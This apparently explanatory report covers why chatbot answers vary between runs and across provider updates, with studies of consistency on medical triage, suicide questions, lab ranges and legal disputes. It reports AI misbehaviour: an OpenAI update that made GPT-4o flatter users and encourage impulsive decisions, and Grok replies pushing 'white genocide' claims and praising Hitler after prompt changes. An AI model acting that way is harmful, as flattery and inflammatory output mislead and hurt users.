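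Making answers repeatable slows chatbots down less than it used to. The system in *Detent* keeps most of the fast code and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. It takes 4% to 17% longer per token when its operator tunes it for the expected load, though its guarantee holds only while those settings stay the same. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using batch-invariant code throughout DeepSeek's training and serving systems, with a negligible slowdown when generating text, for the sake of reproducible training, debugging and consistent behaviour after training. Speed alone is therefore no longer a strong reason to leave answers unrepeatable, although retrofitting an existing service may still be expensive. Ordinary chat users have to rely on the server's operator to turn on repeatable answers.

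### What repeated runs at temperature zero have shown

The best-known measurements come from *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, August 2024), which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B through hosted APIs. Each model ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times, with the temperature set to zero and the seed fixed. The tasks ranged from following directions and naming shapes to European history, accounting and college mathematics. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between the best and worst runs. No model had repeatable accuracy on all eight tasks.

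Individual answers changed more than the totals did. The table shows the results on two of the tasks when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Model and task | Right in at least one run | Right in all ten runs | Same choice in all ten | Same text in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 88% | 44% | 50% | 0% |
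| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 75% | 3% | 7% | 0% |

Mixtral's median accuracy in mathematics was 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so its top answer options were presumably almost equally probable from the start. Models were generally less consistent across repeated runs when their outputs were longer.

Atil and colleagues could not inspect the services' internals and say they can only speculate about the cause. Two of their results fit the batch explanation. Llama-3-8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own GPUs with the usual speed optimisations turned off. A version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained further was also more stable, possibly because no other customers were sharing it. The five models are now far less capable than the best current ones, for which the size of the effect may be different.

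*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running on a single local GPU. Nicholson ran each prompt only 20 or 30 times, then divided the number of different responses by the number of runs.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini (API) | Llama (local) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, same prompt | 0.24 | 0.09 |
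| Temperature 0, slightly reworded prompt | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Temperature 0.7, same prompt | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.24 means that 20 to 30 runs produced five to seven different texts. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text, so in services that sample at such a temperature, deliberate randomness causes far more variation than rounding does.

The difference between the two models at temperature zero is harder to interpret because they differ in much more than where they ran. The local model's score is also puzzling. It ran alone, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, so it should have produced the same text each time a prompt was repeated and scored 0.05 or less. The paper also calls it Llama 3.1 in one place and Llama 3 in another. Because the measures only compare wording, they cannot show how often the advice changed.

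### Search, memory and hidden reasoning

In a chat product, web search and memory can change the model's input between runs a few minutes apart. Randomness in the model's tool calls (its requests to other software, such as a search engine or a calculator) also carries over to later steps. The model samples its search query token by token, so the same question can produce different queries, which bring back different pages.

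Inconsistency compounds when a product makes several model calls for one answer. Atil and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system with four steps, each 95% stable. If the steps vary independently, the system gives the expected result only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, and most of it stays hidden from the user, both in chat products and through the API. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, reasoning is always on in these models, and the model determines when and how much to reason. Two runs can therefore use very different amounts of reasoning, and they can diverge at any hidden token. Different lines of reasoning can still reach the same conclusion, so this doesn't necessarily make answers less stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025)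 had GPT-5 write software tests for 43 requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% each time, and the number of valid tests was the same in all three runs for 33 requirements but varied for the other ten.

### Which models still accept a temperature or a seed

Several leading models no longer let developers set the temperature to zero, the standard advice for getting repeatable answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from any request that uses reasoning, and two of the models always reason. The same rule applies to log probabilities, which outsiders can use to detect that a model has changed. Anthropic's models no longer accept the temperature setting either, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page.

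| Model | Can the caller set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 (through OpenRouter) | No; the service ignores the value |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (through Amazon) | No; it must be 1.0 or left out |
| Open models running on vLLM or SGLang | Yes, and a seed as well |

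If a service ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, researchers may report results "at temperature zero" when the model was sampling as usual. For models without the setting, researchers can learn how much the answers vary only by asking the same question many times.

### What determinism would buy

If a chatbot were fully deterministic, an investigator handling a complaint could rerun the logged input and get the exact answer the user saw. An outside auditor could rerun a request on a copy of the model to check that the provider had served the model it promised. Drift would also be easier to detect, because any difference between two answers to the same input would mean something in the system had changed.

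A system can give the same wrong answer every time, and the definition of determinism in *Vosti* explicitly allows this. Always choosing the most likely token may not even produce the advice the model gives most often. Suppose an answer begins with "Call" 40% of the time and goes on to recommend an ambulance, while two other openings, at 30% each, lead to advice to wait for an appointment. With ordinary sampling, the model tells 60% of users to wait, but at temperature zero it tells everyone to call an ambulance. Temperature zero is safer in this case, but if the 40% opening led to advice to wait and the other two to an ambulance, the model would tell every user who typed those words to wait.

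People also describe the same symptom in different words, and determinism holds only for identical input. In Nicholson's test, small changes in wording at temperature zero roughly doubled or tripled the number of different texts. The conclusion can change as well as the phrasing, as in Lin's example of moral judgments that shifted with a case's label. A deterministic chatbot would score 100% on any test that repeats one prompt, but it could still send one person to hospital and tell another with the same symptom to rest. Testers have to vary the wording and check whether the advice stays the same to find that fault.

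Some deployments do not need deterministic answers. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's output from variation in the process that uses it, and argues that a controlled process does not need every model call to be repeatable. For example, a triage service could let the chatbot phrase its explanation differently each time while fixed rules set the urgency level from the symptoms the patient has confirmed.

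## What providers change behind a product's name

Even a fully deterministic chatbot would change its answer to the question about chest tightness if its provider replaced the model or rewrote its instructions. Providers often make such changes without renaming the product. GPT-4o, for example, received five major updates in ChatGPT during its first year, each involving new training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

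Developers can guard against some changes by pinning a snapshot, which means naming it in every API request. Chat users can't do this.

| Change | What a user might notice | Does pinning a snapshot help? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | A different tone or different advice | Yes, until the provider retires the snapshot |
| Alias moved to a newer snapshot | The same, often from one day to the next | Yes, if the request names the snapshot and not the alias |
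| Edited system prompt | Longer or shorter answers, a new manner, different handling of some topics | No in chat products; API callers write their own prompt anyway |
| New default for reasoning effort | Faster answers, more mistakes on hard questions | No; the caller must also set the effort |
| Routing or fallback to another model | A sudden change in style or ability, sometimes with a label | Not fully; the provider may refuse the request or send it elsewhere |
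| Compressed weights | Often nothing, or slightly more mistakes | Only if the provider treats the compressed model as a new version |
| Infrastructure fault | Odd failures among normal answers | No |

Compressing weights means storing each number with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Users sometimes suspect providers of doing this without announcing it. No provider gave it as a cause of the incidents below, but an outsider cannot rule it out from a model's name.

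### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a Claude model reads and edits a user's files. Its users complained of worsening results in March and April 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, Anthropic blamed three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Models | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Answers that seemed less intelligent |
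| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave much faster answers but slightly worse results on most tasks. A message inside the product told users about the change. Most users stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and the company reversed the change when complaints continued.

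The caching fault was an accident. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, so that the model has a record of why it made its edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of recent conversations to save work on the next message. They discard this copy after a period of inactivity, so when a user came back after more than an hour, the server had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to reduce this work by dropping the old reasoning once, when the user returned. The software instead dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session. The processed copies then stopped matching the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

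The April 16 instruction was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

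The dates and conditions help explain why the complaints seemed to describe a vague decline. Someone who never left a session idle for an hour would have avoided the caching fault, and someone who had manually set the effort to high would presumably have avoided the first change. None of the three was in effect between April 10 and April 16, so a user could see the tool recover and then get worse again within days. Averaged over all users, these effects resembled the ordinary rise and fall of complaints.

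Internal tests missed the problems partly because many staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The caching fault appeared only in stale sessions, and it passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions even when staff tested public builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

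The changes did not affect the API, so a researcher testing Opus 4.6 through it would have found nothing wrong during the weeks when Claude Code was producing worse work with the same model. Some developers were still affected, because the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

Users' records gave better evidence than general complaints. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from reading first towards editing straight away, and was reasoning less. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), these symptoms closely fit the three causes Anthropic identified, although the company's account does not confirm every claim in Laurenzo's analysis.

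Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the exact public build and that it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable.

### Server faults that a pinned snapshot could not prevent

Seven months earlier, in September 2025, Anthropic had published *A postmortem of three recent issues* to explain another run of complaints. These faults were in the servers, so they did affect the API.

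The largest error began on August 5, 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

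The routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. If each message had been routed independently, a user sending 100 messages at the initial rate of 0.8% would have had a 55% chance of at least one bad answer, and nearly everyone's experience would have been slightly worse. Instead, some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports conflicted. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished the rollout to its own platforms on September 16.

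A different problem began on August 25, when a faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit the text, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. Anthropic reversed the setting on September 2.

The remaining fault came from new code for choosing tokens, also deployed in late August. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. With certain batch sizes, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault until Anthropic removed it, believing the new code made it unnecessary. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic withdrew the code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

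Sonnet 4's weights were the same throughout, but the share of requests misrouted peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A developer who had pinned the snapshot therefore got a different quality of service depending on which company's servers ran it. Anthropic told developers in its documentation at the time that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change, which may have been true of the weights.

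Users had begun complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. Its tests did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Afterwards the company developed more sensitive tests, promised to run them continuously on the live service, and replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly slower one. These changes mainly addressed the servers, whereas the faults of 2026 arose in the software around the model.

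### The flattering GPT-4o

The problem with GPT-4o came from its training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

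OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test before release measured flattery. Some expert testers had remarked that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

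The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, to test for flattery, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when its test results are good.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on January 10, 2026, the company reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time on the Standard and Light settings, and unintentionally reduced it on Extended as well. Users who chose Extended got less reasoning for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4. The entry reporting the reduction is dated the same day.

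Automated checks can work faster than this. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after release, when monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content.

### Grok's instructions

Both 2025 incidents involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began with changes to its instructions. Grok also replies to posts on the social network X, and at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the system prompt for these replies without authorisation. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games and a streaming service.

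Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and plainly off topic. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply on the same subject. She told Newsday (2025) that someone had evidently written the response into the system, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. xAI fixed the problem the same day and explained it late on May 15. In its statement, printed by VentureBeat, the company said that the change had bypassed its review process but did not identify who made it or give the wording. xAI promised stricter controls, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

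Less than two months later, an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people. Grok produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning, tested the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible, and disabled the replies after the update had been live 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It then removed the old code and published a new prompt.

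The GitHub archive had not helped anyone predict this. One of the lines xAI blamed never appeared in its published prompts, as Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating the archive by hand. Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live, which would at least make the record complete for the prompts it covers.

### Safeguards that send a request to a weaker model

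Some providers replace the chosen model when a request looks dangerous or sensitive. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could send individual ChatGPT messages to another model when a conversation touched on emotional or sensitive subjects. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the head of ChatGPT said that the chatbot would name the active model if the user asked, but most people would not think to ask. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying subscribers objected to being moved off the model they had selected. OpenAI later described a note that sometimes appeared under such replies, naming the model that wrote them.

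The same sequence occurred with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Automated checks sent suspicious cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, an on-screen notice of the switch appeared at first only in a test version of the command-line tool, with other versions to follow, though request logs recorded which model had answered.

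In June 2026, Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, using hidden safeguards to limit how useful its answers were to requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, the company apologised and made these safeguards visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. Anthropic reasoned that a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer legitimate requests.

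The Claude apps now tell users about these switches with a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, and those about sensitive biology or the development of advanced language models go to Opus 5. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. API callers get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

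These safeguards can make answers less consistent even when the user types the same words. The checks cover the model's entire input, including memory, files and web search results, so a search result that triggers a check can switch one run to a different model. The user with chest tightness should rarely encounter this. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists understanding symptoms among the everyday uses that remain available on Opus 5.5.

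### What the providers disclose

API callers get the most precise information. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI lists dated snapshots with their shutdown dates and promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. An alias such as "gpt-5.6" is less precise. It currently points to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, but the name doesn't show that.

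Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and its *Model deprecations* lists the earliest possible retirement date for each active model. The names of its newer models, such as "claude-opus-5-5", no longer include a date, so a developer has to check the documentation to learn whether the version is fixed. The API version of October 21, 2026 stopped accepting a temperature setting for older snapshots.

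Google Cloud publishes release and retirement dates for its Gemini models. In 2025 it offered aliases that switched automatically to each new stable version. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people already using them. The models still run, but new users cannot repeat earlier studies on them.

Pinning therefore only postpones the change. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from its snapshot date, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. OpenAI will shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. This change is obvious because requests to a retired model fail. The switch is easier to miss in ChatGPT, where existing conversations continued automatically on newer models when OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 in March 2026.

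Since 2023, OpenAI's API has also offered a fingerprint field, a code returned with an answer and meant to change when the company alters the server setup behind the model. The code can alert developers to a change but does not describe it, and ChatGPT users never see it.

Release notes describe many planned updates for chat users, usually in general terms. In its entry for a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI promises a more natural style and better pacing, which would not help a clinic judge whether advice about symptoms had changed. Status pages cover faults. In its first minutes, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services and otherwise reported only a potential issue under investigation. Early notices can hardly include much more, so their usefulness depends on later updates. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status entry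 for the server faults, eventually linked to the full technical explanation.

Of the things providers change, system prompts remain the least consistently disclosed. In May 2025, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* described xAI and Anthropic as among the few large companies checked that made theirs public.

### The argument over notice

Providers have good reasons to change their systems quickly. When outsiders reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. Advance notice would have given attackers time to exploit it. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reduced the harm with an unannounced edit to the system prompt while it prepared to withdraw the flattering version completely. A rule requiring a week's warning before any change would have kept that version in place longer.

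Providers also change products to cut costs and free computing capacity. Anthropic retires old models to make room for new ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connects changes like those in Claude Code with an industry-wide shortage of computing power. Some users suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to save money and used faster responses as an excuse. Anthropic itself mentions both speed and cost.

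Users mostly ask for notice of changes or a fixed version, rather than a veto. One commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted Anthropic at least to tell users when the system prompt had changed, since the company's published test scores came from an older one. Another pointed out that someone working interactively can notice a drop in quality and correct for it, but in an automated process the damage may only show up several tasks later. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model. They were content for the system prompt to stay secret as long as the model behind their published results kept behaving the same way.

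Providers could do most of this and still make changes quickly. A dated entry saying that the system prompt changed on April 16 gives an attacker very little, and the provider can post it after an urgent fix has gone live. A company can also keep secret what triggers its safeguards and still tell users that a weaker model wrote the answer, as Anthropic now does. But notice cannot help with faults that the provider has not discovered, which caused some of the worst episodes. Users depend on the provider's monitoring and their own to catch those.

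Part of the case for notifying users of changes is the harm to people who have grown attached to a chatbot. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

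These results are based on words in posts rather than diagnoses, and people who post on such forums are probably more attached than the average user. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether notice helps. OpenAI had advertised the GPT-5 rollout ahead of time, while Replika's change was sudden, which fits the smaller rise for ChatGPT. But Replika is built for intimate relationships and lost a feature central to some of them, which could also explain the difference. Negative posts increased even after the advertised change, so a warning alone was evidently not enough for many users.

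Continued access to the old version might help users more, but chat users get less of it than developers do. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, which gave chat users 15 days' notice. Developers using the May 2024 snapshot of the same model through the API kept it until October 23, six months after OpenAI announced its shutdown.

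## How often repeated answers disagree on health, legal and factual questions

People who ask a current chatbot the same health question twice usually get the same advice. In two tests of chat products from the summer of 2026, the advice changed on 4% to 22% of questions, depending on the product, the number of repeats and what the researchers counted as a change. On difficult legal questions, older models changed sides far more often.

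### How urgently to seek care

The closest evidence to the chest-tightness example comes from triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested six chat products through their websites on August 15, 2026. They wrote 50 descriptions of urological problems in Chinese, half of them emergencies, and submitted each one three times in new conversations with default settings. They did not tell the products to choose from a list. Two urologists then sorted the answers into three levels: go to the emergency department now, see a doctor routinely, or watch the problem at home.

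| Chat product | Same level in all three runs | Emergencies (of 25) where at least one run advised less than emergency care |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Afu | 96% | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 94% | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 92% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 84% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 3 |

Ant Afu and ChatGPT differ by one case, so their order means little. The eight-case gap between ChatGPT and Claude is less likely to be due to chance.

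The right-hand column scores each case by the worst of its three answers, which gives a different impression from the average. Claude underrated the urgency in five of its 75 answers about emergencies (6.7%). These came from three of the 25 cases, so 12% of the emergencies got at least one answer that could have delayed treatment. In at least two of those three cases, Claude gave the right advice in another run of the same prompt.

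Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about breathing and lung problems twice, through their websites, in July 2026. Physicians compared each pair of answers, ignoring differences in wording, and counted a pair as inconsistent only if the two answers could lead a patient to act differently. ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent on 94.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%. Only one ChatGPT pair, three Gemini pairs and five Grok pairs were outright contradictions. The two rounds were about ten days apart, so an update may have caused some of the changes.

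ChatGPT scored 94% in both tests, but its urology result is slightly stronger because three runs are less likely to all agree than two. When one of three answers differs, the other two still match, so 94% in urology corresponds to about 96% agreement between two runs. The comparison is still loose, because the versions and languages differed and Xiao and colleagues also counted changes in advice about medicines.

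Web search seems to make a language model's triage less consistent. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares four ways of using a model on 50 triage scenarios, with ten runs of each. With web search, the model's urgency level changed at least once on 13 scenarios, the most of the four. A system that works step by step through a selected clinical guideline gave the right level in all ten runs on 47 scenarios, and its answers varied on the other three. When the model read the guideline as a whole instead, its average consistency was almost the same, but it was right every time on only 43. Giving the model the same material on every run may therefore explain most of the consistency, while following the guideline's steps improves accuracy.

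### Questions about suicide

The largest test of repeated answers in a crisis setting is *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the US research institute RAND. The researchers put 30 questions to five models, asking each question 100 times through the chat product and 100 times through an API. They collected 30,000 answers between March 9 and 11, 2026. The API requests used no system prompt and, where the model allowed it, a temperature of 0.7. The researchers used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to judge whether each answer was direct, meaning it gave specific information or guidance on the question.

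Whether a direct answer is good or bad depends on the question. When someone asks for help with suicidal thoughts, a direct answer suggests a crisis line and other support, while a refusal may leave them without help. But a direct answer is dangerous if someone asks how to make an attempt more lethal.

Cantor and colleagues focus on the difference between the two routes, but they also publish the number of direct answers for every question. Readers can use these counts to calculate pairwise agreement on whether to answer directly.

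| Model | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 94.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 90.6% |
| All five | 96.4% | 93.0% |

On average, the chat products were less consistent than the API versions, much as Wang and colleagues found when they scored answers as right or wrong. Claude and Gemini were exceptions. Through the API, Claude answered some of the riskiest questions in most runs and declined them in the rest, whereas its chat product always declined them. Claude's more consistent version was also the safer one, but Llama's was not. Llama's API version treated each question the same way in all 100 runs, and it always answered a very-high-risk question about lethality that its chat product declined in 99 of 100 runs.

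Averages of this kind also hide a few questions on which a product's responses split almost evenly between answering directly and not. When the researchers asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, Grok's chat product answered directly in 53 of 100 runs, while the other four products each did so in at least 98. When the user said they felt they had exhausted all options and asked whether suicide might be justified, ChatGPT's chat product answered directly in 34 runs and Gemini's in 52.

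Errors by the grading model could create some of these splits. In a sample of 300 answers, its labels matched those of human coders for 96.3% of answers overall, but for only 90% of answers to high-risk questions. But grading errors can't explain most of the pattern, because the model gave all 100 answers the same label on many high-risk questions.

The RAND group had used the same 30 questions in an earlier test. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that in October 2024 the researchers ran each question 100 times on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro through cloud APIs. All three models declined the very-high-risk questions, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* In the 2026 test, the newer Claude model answered those questions directly in 289 of 600 API runs, and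 the newer OpenAI model did so in one. Even 100 refusals of the same question by one version of a model are therefore weak evidence of how its successor will respond.

### Laboratory reference ranges

A blood test result means little without its reference interval, the range that laboratories treat as normal, but patients often leave out the interval when they ask a chatbot about their results. In *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the upper and lower limits of many different tests. The imaginary patient was always 30 years old, 170 cm tall and 70 kg, and either male or female. The researchers sent 100 copies of each prompt through the API twice a day for five days, for a total of 726,000 requests.

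The spread of answers, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean), had a median of 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper limits. If the answers for an upper limit averaged 100, a typical answer would differ from that by about 16. GPT-3.5 Turbo's upper limits varied nearly four times as much as GPT-4o's.

These figures come from only 246,842 of the answers, covering 47 tests. Meyer and colleagues dropped 75 other tests because the models did not use one unit consistently, although some of the differences were harmless, such as "liter" and "litre". Other errors were serious. For example, one answer gave the usual range for ciclosporin, a drug that transplant patients take, as 50 to 200 nanograms per millilitre, then multiplied both limits by the patient's weight to get 3,500 to 14,000. A level of 1,000 would be far above the first range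 but far below the second.

Answers varied most for tests that laboratories have not standardised. Lower limits for those tests varied about three times as much as for well-standardised ones. Some of this variation may not be error, since laboratories using different methods can have different valid ranges for such a test. But a patient who gets only one range cannot tell whether it applies to them, so it is safer to give the chatbot the range printed on the laboratory's report.

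### Legal disputes

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) deliberately chose hard cases, using 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into five paragraphs, with the names changed and the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times through the API with the temperature at zero.

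Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed sides at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. Newer models have since replaced all three. These percentages overstate the chance that two lawyers asking once each would get opposite answers. A question counts as unstable even if only one of its 20 answers differs from the rest, and in that case only 10% of pairs of answers disagree. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions like this.

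Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. Its temperature is fixed at 1, which should make its answers vary more, but it changed sides on only 28% of the questions, less often than GPT-4o did at a temperature of zero. So a temperature of zero is a poor guide to which model will be more consistent.

A legal expert then compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions. The analysis was sound in every answer, but the model had weighed the arguments differently. In one dispute about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than the state's interest required, and the models found that it did in some runs but not in others. A lawyer who read only one of these answers would see competent reasoning and no sign that another run might favour the other side.

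### True-or-false claims

For *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), Cicek, Ulu and colleagues collected 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false, using the same prompt ten times. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. According to SciTechDaily, the 2024 test used the free version of ChatGPT.

| Answers to the same hypothesis | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
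|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

ChatGPT was consistent on 86.8% of the hypotheses, counting both those it got right every time and those it got wrong every time. SciTechDaily reports a consistency of about 73%, which counts only those it got right every time.

Part of this consistency came from ChatGPT's tendency to answer "true". In 2025 it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support. A chatbot that answered "true" every time would be perfectly consistent and still score well, because most published hypotheses are supported. The test also treats each article's finding as correct, though some may be wrong.

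### Product recommendations

A chatbot can recommend a different list of products almost every time even if its chance of naming each product stays the same. Suppose it chooses from ten brands and includes each one independently with a probability of 70%. Two answers will contain exactly the same brands only 0.4% of the time, but over 100 runs a given brand will usually appear between 61 and 79 times. The chatbot would look very erratic if measured by exact agreement between lists, but fairly stable if measured by the share of runs that name each brand.

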